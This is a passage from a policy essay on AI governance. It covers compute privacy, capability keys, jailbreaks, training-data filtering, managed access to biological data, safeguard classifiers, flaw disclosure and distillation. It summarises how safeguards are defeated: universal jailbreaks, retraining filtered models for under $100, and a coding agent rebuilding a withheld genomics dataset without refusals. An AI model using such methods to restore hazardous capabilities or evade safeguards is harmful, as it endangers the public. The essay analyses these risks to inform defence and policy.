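So far, privacy worries about compute governance have been easy to answer. If only a few companies can afford dangerous amounts of compute, officials can watch those companies and ignore everyone else. Once smaller amounts are dangerous, monitoring compute also means watching the researchers, hobbyists and small businesses that Sastry and colleagues wanted to leave alone.

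Kembery takes his account of the right to privacy from the philosopher Andrei Marmor. On this account, people have an interest in controlling what they reveal about themselves, and greatly reducing that control "without adequate justification" violates their right. Whether a marketplace may ask users for their names therefore depends on how much harm asking would prevent. Kembery accepts that if the compute available on these markets adds no real risk, as he thought might be true in 2024, governments should protect the markets from overregulation.

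He sets out five research questions that would help to decide:

1. Who uses decentralized compute, and do they include people abroad who are evading AI or export restrictions?
2. What do they use it for? Many may be rendering video games or running climate models.
3. How much do they value anonymity, compared with low prices and short contracts?
4. What kind of privacy do they want? Some may be willing to give their names but not their purposes, or the reverse.
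5. How good are their reasons for wanting it?

The first two questions are the most important for estimating risk, but they are hard to answer in an anonymous market. A survey would mainly reach people with nothing to hide. Marketplaces could publish totals by type of workload, which would help describe ordinary use but reveal little about rare misuse. The third and fourth questions are easier to answer, and the answers would be useful immediately. If most customers came for the price, they would lose little by identifying themselves. If they objected only to revealing their purpose, a marketplace could ask only for their names.

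On the fifth question, Kembery gives "the NSA is spying on me" as an example of an unconvincing reason, but he dismisses it too quickly. For a journalist or political organizer under a repressive government, fear of official surveillance is the best reason to want anonymous compute, and a worldwide marketplace will have such customers. A record of who rented what would also be valuable to their governments. A separate organization could partly solve this by confirming that customers are real without telling the marketplace who they are, though a court or a hacker could still get the names.

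The case for privacy is even stronger for local models. Hospitals have used them to remove patients' names from radiology reports, and lawyers can use them without sending a client's secrets to an outside company. To monitor these uses, a government would need access to what people do on their own computers, which would be far more intrusive than asking for their names when they rent computing power.

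Decentralized training can also protect privacy. Kryś and colleagues point out that the owners of private data, such as recordings from cars, may be willing to train a shared model on their own machines even if they would never give the data to an AI company. The same methods could let several countries build a model together while each keeps its data within its borders. A rule that discouraged all decentralized training would also lose these benefits.

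### Mueller's objection

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks attempts to govern AI as such rest on a mistake about what AI is. In *Rethinking AI Governance*, Mueller (2024) argues that the label refers to a worldwide system of computing devices, networks, data and software that has been developing for decades, not to a distinct technology. In *It's Just Distributed Computing*, he presents machine learning as a general function of that system and argues that people raised the same policy concerns about the system's earlier applications. If he is right, a government would have to control distributed computing as a whole to control AI as such. Mueller considers proposals to do this either unworkable or a dangerous concentration of power, and prefers rules for particular applications.

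The objection doesn't apply to every control on compute. A government can supervise a dozen companies with enormous data centers without supervising computing in general. The November rule starts at the equivalent of 760 specialized chips, and customer checks based on chip-hours would also exclude nearly all ordinary computer use. The long history of machine learning doesn't establish how dangerous the newest systems are either, because an old technology can acquire a new and much more harmful use.

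But Mueller is right that a compute policy will end up covering ordinary computers if it tries to keep a fixed capability out of everyone's reach. Its limit has to keep falling, like the cap on training runs in Scher and colleagues' agreement. Kembery likewise writes that if a phone is enough to draw out a dangerous capability, governments face the "impossible task" of regulating almost every device. He and Mueller therefore disagree less about that outcome than about what to do before it happens.

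Mueller's alternative works well where an identifiable organization uses AI for a regulated activity, such as lending or medicine. It helps less against a person who already intends to break the law, because a rule against AI-assisted attacks adds little to existing laws against attacks. Controls on large amounts of compute can stop some of these people earlier, or at least make their projects slower and more expensive. Extending those controls to small amounts quickly erodes everyone else's privacy and has little chance of catching anyone, so governments have good reason to leave personal computers alone and look for protection elsewhere.

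## Governing information that unlocks dangerous capabilities

A government that leaves personal computers alone can still try to limit what people know about using them. Kembery's third target, dangerous inputs, covers this information. It includes jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards, and capability keys, which bring out abilities with little extra compute. A capability key could be a well-chosen set of training examples or a program that keeps a model working through a long task.

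Jailbreaks matter only for models that have safeguards, and a developer that hosts its own model can often block a jailbreak after learning of it. A capability key works just as well on a model without safeguards, and it doesn't depend on a flaw that the developer could fix.

Kembery also counts efficient designs for distributed training and the weights of dangerous models as capability keys, although both fall under his other targets too. The term is most useful for know-how that people apply to a model they already have.

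### Information hazards

Kembery compares dangerous inputs to the "infohazards" that worry biologists. In 2011, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk from the actual or possible spread of true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. Several of the types he listed apply to AI. A data hazard is specific content, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without the details. An attention hazard arises when someone points out which of many available facts are dangerous.

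A dataset that teaches a model hazardous biology is a data hazard. The news that a certain kind of training greatly improves hacking is an idea hazard, because competent engineers can work out the details. A public list of the datasets that most need protection would be an attention hazard, so it is awkward for a government to publish rules about those datasets.

Jailbreaks are an unusual case because they depend on facts about a particular product. Unlike a pathogen's sequence, which stays the same, a jailbreak becomes useless once the developer has changed the model to resist it.

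### How a finished model gains abilities

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) sorts the ways of improving a finished model into five groups. People can give the model tools, such as a calculator or a web browser. They can write better prompts, for example by including a few solved problems. They can write agent software, often called scaffolding, that splits a task into steps and passes results between copies of the model. They can generate many answers and choose the best. Or they can fine-tune the model on a small amount of better data.

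These methods improve different skills, so Davidson and colleagues compared them by their compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the help of a method, and an unaided model would need compute C′ to reach that score, then:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

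Toolformer, for example, is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which had used about 20 times as much training compute, on tests of facts and mathematics. The fine-tuning therefore improved Toolformer's results on those tests by more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of running the model |
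|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting a model to reason in steps | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Toolformer | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Agent software | More than 10 on a programming test | None | 80 times |
| Training a small model on a larger one's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |

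Kembery estimates from these results that such methods can match 5 to 20 times the training compute for less than 1 percent of the cost. A fivefold gain would let a model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of the EU threshold, match a model at the threshold on the task in question.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. Many of the gains applied only to a narrow set of tasks, whereas more training compute tends to improve a model on a wide range of tasks. It was also unclear how large the total gain from combining methods could be.

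Developers have since built some of these methods into training. People first got models to reason in steps by prompting them to, and OpenAI later trained o1 to do it. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated the gain from that training in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. It fitted a curve relating training compute to test scores for OpenAI's models, then used the curve to estimate how much compute GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed to match o1. On PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much training compute as it used, although o1 probably used less than 20 percent more than GPT-4o.

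The central estimate across several tests and models was around 10 times, but estimates for Anthropic's Claude models ranged from 1 to 100. Epoch AI called the figures highly uncertain. Some of the gain also came from letting the models reason for longer, and about a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement. Still, the gain did not stay with one company for long. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, and by January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had published the weights of its own reasoning model and a description of its training.

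Agent software may now improve models' performance less than it once did. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared models in a basic setup with the best agents built by outsiders on a set of software engineering problems. In late 2024 the best agent software raised the average success rate by almost 40 percent. The difference later shrank, perhaps because the models had improved or because the test had become too easy to show a difference.

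Simply letting a model work for longer still makes a large difference to what it can do. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported tests of leading models on hacking tasks. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, the models succeeded four times out of five on tasks that take a human expert about 2 hours. Raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased this to about 14 hours. Newer models gained more than older ones. Extra tokens soon stopped raising scores on a test of health advice, where a model can't easily check its own work.

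Information policy cannot restrict this method, because everyone knows about it and it requires only money. Testers can respond by using larger budgets before release. Davidson and colleagues also suggested a "safety buffer", in which a developer adds protections while its model is still somewhat below the level considered dangerous, because later enhancements could raise it to that level.

### Where someone could intervene

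Developers can keep hazardous knowledge out of a model, and whoever holds dangerous data can restrict access to it. Once a model is in use, its developer can block harmful requests and repair flaws that people report. Companies and websites can also limit what they publish. Most of these controls fail either when the information becomes public or when the developer releases the weights:

| Control | Once the information is public | Once the weights are out |
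|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Weak, because users can supply what the developer removed | Works until someone retrains the model |
| Tiered access to biological data | Fails for data already public | Still works if the data stays restricted |
| Classifiers on hosted models | Still work if the developer updates them | Fail, because users can leave them out |
| Private reporting of flaws | The developer can still repair its hosted model | Old copies keep the flaw |
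| Company policies on hazardous findings | Fail | Protect only what the weights don't reveal |
| Moderation by platforms | Can slow copying | Can slow copying |

### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a developer could make an open-weight model safer by leaving hazardous biology out of its training data. They used a language model to extract key terms from about 24,000 documents on sensitive topics, then searched the training text for documents containing at least two of the terms. The search flagged about 8 percent of the main collection. A small classifier could then check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones, using less than 1 percent of the compute needed for training. The strictest version skipped this step and removed every flagged document.

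The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and some on the full collection. To measure hazardous knowledge, they used multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology. The original test was easy to game because always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent. They therefore removed questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone. On a version that did not show the answer choices together, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not measurably reduce their general abilities.

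O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on biology papers. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with post-training safeguards did. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid one of the post-training safeguards.

This is a large relative improvement, but the obstacle is still small in absolute terms. The models were trained on 550 billion tokens, and 300 million is about 0.05 percent of that. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculate that someone who already had suitable data could reverse the filter for less than $100.

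They also tested filtering on specialized biological models, which predict the properties of proteins. They trained versions with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, leaving out proteins from viruses. Filtering worked better on larger models. From the smallest size to the largest, filtered models improved only 36 percent as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99 percent as much for other proteins.

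Retraining on the missing proteins almost entirely restored the lost performance. For the largest model, the most expensive recovery took between 14 × 10¹⁸ and 24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or $47 to $79 of computing time. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the original training on 315 billion tokens took:

6 × 3 × 10⁹ × 3.15 × 10¹¹ ≈ 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP

Undoing the filter therefore took less than half of 1 percent of the compute used for training. The cost of undoing it rose by a factor of three to six between the 650-million and 3-billion-parameter models, so the filter would offer more protection in a much larger model. But if the cost kept rising at a similar rate, restoring a model ten times larger than the 3-billion-parameter one would cost only a few hundred dollars, or perhaps a little over a thousand.

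A user can also get around filtering without retraining the model, by supplying the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well, though they point out that a person who can find such a passage may not need the model much. They reduced the problem by adding a safeguard that disrupts how the model processes hazardous topics, but none of their defenses withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

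Filtering also seems to work only for precise knowledge. Models trained without toxic text can still produce it, probably because being rude or agreeing to a harmful request doesn't depend on facts found in a few documents.

### Restricting biological data

If computing time costs less than $100, the attacker's main difficulty is getting the data. O'Brien and colleagues note that the research dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and that a truly dangerous dataset might be much harder to produce. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black estimate that training AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million in 2021 and might cost as little as $50,000 on modern hardware. By contrast, the protein structures it learned from took decades of laboratory work and cost about $12 billion.

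They support a proposal by Bloomfield and colleagues for Biosecurity Data Levels, under which most biological data would stay open. Researchers who wanted one of the most worrying new datasets would need to prove their identity and get approval for the intended use. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, applies the same approach to AI tools in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026). It proposes levels of access based on a tool's risk, criteria for deciding who is a legitimate user, and ways to check that users meet them.

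Few biological AI tools now have any safeguards. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covered notable models and found safeguards in 95 percent of the leading language models, compared with 1.4 percent of the other biological models. Almost half of all the models came with their training data.

Restrictions can't recall data that is already public, and withholding a convenient collection of it may not help much. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used Anthropic's Claude Code to retrain an open-weight genomics model on material its developers had filtered out. Earlier researchers had done the same and withheld their dataset, but Claude Code assembled a similar one from public sources. The project took a weekend, cost about $760, and met no refusals.

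The experiment shows that coding agents make such work easier, but not that the retrained model was dangerous. Its improvement on viruses it had not seen wasn't statistically significant, and other public models already performed better on some of the relevant tasks. Lukosiute also had published training code that the earlier researchers lacked. Righetti and colleagues conclude that filtering slows attackers but doesn't stop them, and that governments should concentrate on new data and on physical steps such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

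A tool that its developer keeps private may be similarly vulnerable if a coding agent can rebuild it from a published paper. In October 2026, AISI tested whether leading agents could do this to find out what it would mean for managed access.

### Safeguards on hosted models

Developers that host their own models can add a classifier, a separate model that checks requests, answers or both and blocks those it flags as harmful. Anthropic trained one such system, its Constitutional Classifiers, on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In tests that Anthropic published in early 2025, the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded fell from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. When Anthropic then invited the public to try to break the system, four people got through every stage, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a method that works on a wide range of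 harmful requests.

AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. However, its experts took 40 times longer to find one for biological misuse in one model than in another released six months earlier. The time rose from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

Several hours would discourage many casual users, but it is not long for a determined group of experts. The comparison covers one kind of request on two models, and protection varies between companies. Expert time may also become a less useful measure as attackers automate the search for jailbreaks. In February 2026, AISI described an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

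A classifier can remain useful after a jailbreak becomes public, because the developer can train it on the new attack. A classifier that reads the model's answers can also block some harmful results without recognizing the method behind them, which gives some protection against unknown capability keys. Classifiers are less effective when dangerous work looks like ordinary work. Lukosiute's requests to the coding agent were mostly routine programming, so a classifier that looks for alarming biology questions could easily miss them.

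### Reporting flaws and withholding findings

Security researchers customarily keep a flaw private until the company can fix it, often with a time limit of 90 days. In September 2025, AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explored how far this practice could work for AI safeguards. It suits hosted models best, because one fix protects every user.

AI flaws are harder to repair than most software bugs. A programmer can often fix a bug by changing a few lines of code, but a jailbreak exploits behavior a model has learned, and blocking one version may leave close variants working. The same jailbreak may also work on other companies' models, so whoever reports it has to decide whom else to tell.

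Someone who finds a capability key may not know whom to tell. Righetti and colleagues sent a draft of their findings to safety teams at leading AI companies, government testing institutes and biosecurity experts, and offered to delay publication by up to 90 days. Sharing the draft early gave companies a chance to make their coding agents refuse similar requests, but nobody could restore the filter on the genomics model.

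Companies also discover capability keys, and their own rules then determine who finds out. Kembery examined a policy that the AI company Conjecture published in 2022. It set levels of secrecy but didn't explain which technologies belonged at each level. It left that decision to an appointed coordinator, who faced no stated consequences for mistakes. Kembery found no other company with an explicit policy like it in 2024. He wants companies to publish their policies so that outsiders can compare them and hold companies responsible for leaks.

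Such a policy has to work before the information gets out. Employees also have to recognize a hazard early, when its importance may be unclear and publishing the information could help their careers. A company could reduce this conflict of interest by having someone outside the project decide whether to publish, although outsiders may understand the work less well.

Platforms become the last point of control when somebody posts the information publicly. Hugging Face prohibits code designed to damage computer systems and tools whose main purpose is to get around another service's restrictions. Kembery says he needed about two minutes to find a post there on defeating software that protects artists' work from imitation by AI. The example illustrates how much judgment moderators need, since a harmful method can look like ordinary research, and removing it may draw attention to it. However, one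 post about art protection is weak evidence of how the site would treat a serious biological hazard.

### Whether slowing the spread buys useful time

Kembery accepts that moderation will miss some information, but argues that even slowing its spread slightly can have a compounding effect, for example if a person tells one other person instead of five. A head start of days or hours could then mean "the difference between deploying patches and serious harms".

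The arithmetic is less encouraging than the example, because going from five to one is a drastic reduction. Suppose that everyone who learns a piece of information passes it to r new people, and that this happens in rounds. The number of new people reached in round n is rⁿ, so the number of rounds before a million people hear it in a single round is:

n = ln(1,000,000) ÷ ln(r)

| New people told by each person | Rounds needed |
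|---|---|
| 5 | 8.6 |
| 4 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 19.9 |
| 1 | Never |

If moderators prevent one in five transmissions, each person tells four others instead of five. This delays the spread by only about one and a half rounds, or a day and a half if a round takes a day. To stop the growth, moderators would have to prevent four in five.

Information doesn't spread this evenly in practice. A single popular post can reach a million people without any chain of messages, which makes early removal more valuable than the table suggests. But the number of people who know something is a poor measure of danger when one capable attacker is enough. That person may search for the information or get it from a private group that no moderator can see.

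The delay is most useful when it gives defenders time to finish a defense. If the information is a jailbreak for a hosted model, the developer may be able to block it within hours or days, and Kembery's claim holds. If it is a way to find a particular software flaw, a few weeks may be enough to repair the software, though many users will install the repair late. Biological defenses take longer, and a country that does not yet require DNA screening can't set it up in a day and a half.

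A capability key for an open-weight model is the worst case, because a short delay makes no lasting difference unless a defense outside the model can be prepared. The delay still reduces the number of people who can misuse the key in the meantime, and it may keep the key from people who aren't trying very hard. Because these benefits are modest, Kembery puts more weight on earlier decisions. He would move quickly on steps a developer can reverse, such as giving access through an API, and slow down or pause before irreversible ones. In some cases he thinks the safest choice is not to fund the research.

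### Free expression and the right to science

Restrictions on information conflict with freedom of speech and with the idea that knowledge belongs to everyone. Vinodkumar Prabhakaran and colleagues argued in 2022 that a human-rights approach to AI includes the right to share in scientific advancement. They based this right on Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and took it to cover scientific knowledge, its uses and the methods behind it.

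Kembery calls the right absurd if taken literally, because companies patent their inventions, keep some matters confidential and have staff sign secrecy agreements. Patents are a poor example because an inventor has to publish how the invention works to get one. A patent therefore limits who may use an idea but not who may learn it. Secrecy agreements support his point better, but they bind people who chose to sign them, so they don't show that a government may silence someone who never agreed.

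A stronger reply is that the Declaration itself allows legal limits that protect other people's rights and the general welfare. The dispute is then over which limits are necessary. American courts are especially suspicious of orders that stop publication in advance, but the law can punish some sharing of information based on intent. Federal law, for example, makes it a crime to teach someone how to make a weapon of mass destruction with the intent that they use it in a violent crime. A similar rule for AI would not affect researchers and journalists, but it would do little about people who post hazardous material out of curiosity or to gain a reputation.

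Most of the controls described here don't involve government censorship. The First Amendment doesn't prevent a developer from filtering its own training data or a website from deleting a post. Those decisions can still affect many people, and companies may make them for selfish reasons, such as hiding an embarrassing flaw. Under tiered access to data, officials or a committee would decide who counts as a legitimate scientist. Independent researchers and people in poorer countries could find it harder to qualify, even if they have good reasons for wanting the data.

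Deciding which information to restrict is also hard. Kembery wants people to share ways of making models cheaper and more energy-efficient, but he lists powerful techniques for shrinking models among the possible capability keys, and the same paper could easily fit both descriptions. A rule would have to specify which dangerous abilities matter and how much a method must improve them to count as hazardous. Researchers often don't know whether a method meets that threshold until others have tried it.

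Secrecy can also weaken the research that makes AI safer. Developers had more faith in safeguards added after training until researchers broke them and published the results. If attacks stay private, developers may keep relying on defenses that attackers have already beaten. Filtering can also hinder useful work, since predicting how a virus might mutate can help someone design a vaccine. And if a coding agent can rebuild a dataset in a weekend, withholding it hinders colleagues who want to check the research more than it hinders an attacker.

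Developers can reduce these drawbacks. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and filtering code but withheld the documents they had filtered out. They also suggest that a developer could host a filtered model and connect it to a database of hazardous knowledge only for trusted users. Maiwald and colleagues describe a way to concentrate such knowledge in a small part of the network during training. Developers can then give approved researchers the full model and everyone else a version with that part removed.

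Researchers can report that a jailbreak got past a safeguard, and how much effort it took, without publishing the method, as AISI did in its comparison of expert time. Readers then have to trust the testers, so a second group with the same access should be able to repeat the test.

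## Cases the three categories share or miss

A jailbreak fits only Kembery's third category, but some cases fit two or all three, and others fit none. An overlap or gap is a problem only if it would change what a regulator does.

### Model weights and distributed training

Kembery lists the weights of dangerous models twice, under algorithms and again among the capability keys, because people can train a small model on a larger model's outputs or merge several models into a stronger one. The weights are therefore both a finished product and material for improving other models.

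While a developer keeps a model's weights private, thinking of them as a product or as a capability key leads to the same action, which is to secure the file. The two labels can lead to different actions when the developer is deciding whether to publish. Suppose a dangerous model is so large that it runs only on expensive servers. An official who thinks of the weights as a product will ask who can afford to run the model, and may conclude that few criminals can. But one well-funded group could run it for a week, collect its answers to thousands of difficult questions, and publish a laptop-sized model trained on them. The capability key label is useful because an official who uses it is more likely to consider this possibility.

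Kembery also gives different advice for the two categories. He recommends matching the level of access to models to evidence about benefits and harms, but for hazardous information he leans toward secrecy, and sometimes toward not funding the research. Someone who applied both recommendations to the same weights could reach opposite decisions, and his general rule of slowing down before irreversible steps settles only the clearest cases.

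A method for distributed training, such as DiLoCo, fits all three categories. It is an algorithm, it spreads as information in papers and code, and it lets people use compute outside large data centers. The most useful label depends on whether the method has been published. Before publication, only the inventors can hold it back. Kembery wants developers, before they publish research like DiPaCo, Google DeepMind's design for spreading a model across many sites, to assess how much it could help malicious people. But Google DeepMind had already published DiPaCo when he wrote. After publication, officials can still track chips or regulate marketplaces, but they gain little by treating the method as a secret.

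### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to give similar answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Microsoft trained its Phi series, Kembery's main example of a capable small model, partly on textbook-style questions that GPT-3.5 had written.

The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model against its terms of service. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach legitimately. To detect distillation, a company therefore has to look for patterns across many accounts. Fortune (2026) covered the accusation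 partly as a question of where standard industry practice begins.

In a joint advisory in September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' strategy. They said the companies reached the models through resellers called "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from, and that the companies shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

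In the advisory, the agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after the first versions of both, so the claim could apply only to later versions. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published for anyone to download. This doesn't refute the main accusation, but it shows how easily a list of "malicious" distillation can include ordinary use.

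Distillation is a serious problem for Kembery's access policies. Even under structured access, a competitor that collects enough of a model's answers can make an approximate copy of it without access to the weights. If the competitor then publishes its own weights, as Moonshot does, anyone can download abilities that were once available only through an API.

What a regulator does about this depends heavily on the label:

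| If officials treat distillation as | They would mainly | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Strengthen security around the file | Nobody takes the file |
| A way around compute thresholds | Count the teacher's training compute toward the student's total | The student's developer may not reveal the teacher |
| Abuse of a service | Identify customers and watch for unusual use | Honest heavy users can look similar |
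| A problem of training data | Make developers report where their data came from | Foreign developers may refuse or lie |

The agencies treated distillation as abuse of a service. They told American companies to detect suspicious accounts, share information about them, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Altered answers could hurt honest customers, including safety researchers who need many samples to measure bias.

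In October, Anthropic reported in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new methods had reduced the data harvested by around 90 to 99 percent, though it called the evidence early. For a campaign of 16 million exchanges, a 90 percent cut would leave 1.6 million and a 99 percent cut 160,000, so the defense might only inconvenience a competitor or might end the campaign. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, points out that distillers can also buy other people's conversations with a model, which is harder to stop. He reports that China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

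Anthropic argues that distilled copies of a model are unlikely to keep its safeguards. This is a good reason for concern, though Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping competitors. A copy's developer can add its own safeguards, and Moonshot made at least a modest attempt when it removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training.

### Training data

Kembery covers some training data, because he counts powerful fine-tuning datasets as capability keys. He leaves out ordinary documents that are individually harmless, though a well-chosen set of them can make a small model much more capable.

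Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, make the case for governing training data more broadly. Most earlier work on data dealt with harms to consumers and creators, such as breaches of privacy and copyright. They are more interested in using data to monitor and limit what advanced models can do, and they make five main proposals:

- Data producers would plant canary tokens, which are unique strings of text. If a model later repeats one, the producer has evidence that the developer trained on its data.
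- Developers would filter malicious content out of their training sets.
- Developers and data vendors would have to report on their datasets.
- Companies would protect datasets, and the software that generates them, from theft.
- Data vendors would check who their customers are.

Hausenloy and colleagues admit that data is hard to control. One person's use of a dataset doesn't stop anyone else from using it, owners often can't exclude others, copying is easy, and models can increasingly generate new data. But the difficulty varies with the stage of training. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington, compares the stages in *The Weakest Link*. The first stage, pretraining, takes trillions of tokens of raw text, much of it from public websites. Fine-tuning takes millions of curated examples, and reinforcement learning takes millions of tasks with solutions,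 or interactive environments for practice. Customer checks make more sense for the later stages, because developers often buy that material from specialist vendors.

*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) presents data as a more durable basis for policy than model size, partly because it is hard to predict what models of a given size will be able to do. Existing rules on sensitive data would also apply. The argument is persuasive for specialized models, where the subject of the data reveals a lot about the risk, but weaker for general-purpose models, which learn from text on nearly everything.

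Regulators would need to combine data rules with compute rules. As *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) explains, compute can show that someone trained a model but not what data they used. President Biden's revoked executive order set a compute threshold for reporting that was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, so an official who knew only the FLOP total could not have told which threshold applied.

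Some governments have begun to regulate training data itself. China requires it to come from lawful sources, and the European Union requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Officials can use a summary to decide which models to examine more closely, but they have to rely on the developer's honesty.

Synthetic data, which models generate, weakens these rules. Thakur and Hausenloy warn in *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance with Synthetic Data* that it could undermine both data and compute governance. A developer who can generate millions of good examples has less need to buy data from a vendor, so vendors' customer checks would miss that developer. Thakur and Hausenloy also see safety uses for synthetic data, such as training models to resist attacks and reducing bias.

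Adding ordinary data to Kembery's list would therefore mainly give a regulator a reason to demand records. Restricting ordinary text would be much harder to justify, since nearly all its uses are harmless and most of it is already public.

### Talent and energy

Neither triad has a category for talent or energy. Buchanan treats skilled people as the source of better algorithms, and he later named energy as another factor in competition with China. Omitting talent was already hard to defend in 2023, when CSET's survey found that most AI researchers would spend extra money on people rather than compute.

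ARI puts energy, data and talent beside compute and argues that AI systems are "only as strong as their weakest input". Taken literally, this means:

capability = min(compute, energy, data, talent)

The formula works well for energy, because chips do nothing without electricity. It works less well for the other inputs, which can partly replace one another. Talented researchers find methods that need less compute, and a developer with plenty of compute can generate synthetic data. A country weak in one of these inputs may therefore do better than the formula implies.

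By ARI's figures, American data centers used between 184 and 231 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, compared with about 140 in China. But China uses about twice as much electricity overall and can direct new supply to data centers more quickly. A single 10-gigawatt training run, the size that Epoch AI sketched across 23 American sites, shows how much supply the largest developers may need. If it ran for a full year, it would use:

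10 GW × 8,760 hours = 87.6 terawatt-hours

That is 38 to 48 percent of what all American data centers used in 2024. ARI recommends faster permits for energy projects and pre-approved sites for data centers.

ARI expected China to produce about 77,000 doctorates in science and engineering in 2025 and the United States about 40,000. These figures are at best a rough guide to AI talent, since most of those graduates won't work on AI, and the United States was still attracting more of the very best AI researchers as of 2022. ARI wants easier visas for skilled workers and regular tracking of how AI researchers move between companies and countries.

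These omissions matter a great deal for Buchanan's goal of national competition but less for Kembery's goal of limiting harm. Officials already use electricity consumption to help find large data centers, but they can learn almost nothing from it about a person with a laptop. The need for talent is a real barrier to misuse, but officials can't easily ration talent, and AI is reducing the need for it, as Lukosiute's weekend project with a coding agent showed.

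### Deployment, users and intent

Kembery worries about failures as well as misuse. In one of his examples, a model escapes strict testing because it is below the reporting threshold, and an operator then installs it in critical infrastructure despite a security flaw. None of his three targets deals with this case, because the operator may have obtained the weights legally, rented ordinary cloud servers, and used no jailbreak or capability key. A rule for the operator would help, such as a requirement to test the whole system and keep a manual backup.

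*The Conscience Fallacy* similarly criticizes AI governance in general for inferring "the safety of the system from the security of the component". A model that only drafts emails becomes more dangerous when a company lets it send them, move money or change its own software. The weights stay the same, so a regulator who looks only at the model will miss the change.

The categories also omit intent, although it appears in the policies Kembery attaches to them. OpenAI's testers removed the safeguards from gpt-oss for research, and a criminal could do the same with the same tools. Kembery's access policies and marketplace tiers need a way to tell such users apart, which a list of technical targets cannot provide. Laws that regulate particular actors or uses address that problem directly.

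### Dangerous information that a model produces

Kembery's dangerous inputs all act on a model, but a model can also produce information that is dangerous in itself. He blurs this distinction when he mentions "nuclear capability keys", apparently meaning nuclear secrets, which are dangerous whether or not anyone gives them to a model.

In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. Because the problem lies in the mathematics itself, it existed before anyone noticed it. The companies said the findings were not an immediate threat and did not affect the post-quantum standards, newer methods that the US standards agency NIST selected to withstand quantum computers.

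A mathematical weakness does not unlock a model, and someone who learned of it might be able to exploit it without using AI at all. It therefore falls outside Kembery's three targets, although several related things fall inside them:

| What could cause harm | Kembery's category | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|
| The weakness itself | None | Restricted access to the findings and told the government |
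| The method for getting a model to find it | Capability key | Withheld their methods |
| The model that found it | Weights, under algorithms | Tightened security around their most capable models |
| Customers asking a model for new attacks | Jailbreaks, if customers get past the safeguards | Began adding safeguards |

Only the first has a lasting remedy that doesn't involve AI, which is to replace the vulnerable cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to do this on their own systems by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended. Once an organization switches, the weakness no longer threatens its new messages, although an attacker who stored old ones might still read them. An official who treated the finding as a dangerous input might focus on the models' safeguards, which offer no protection if an employee leaks a written proof.

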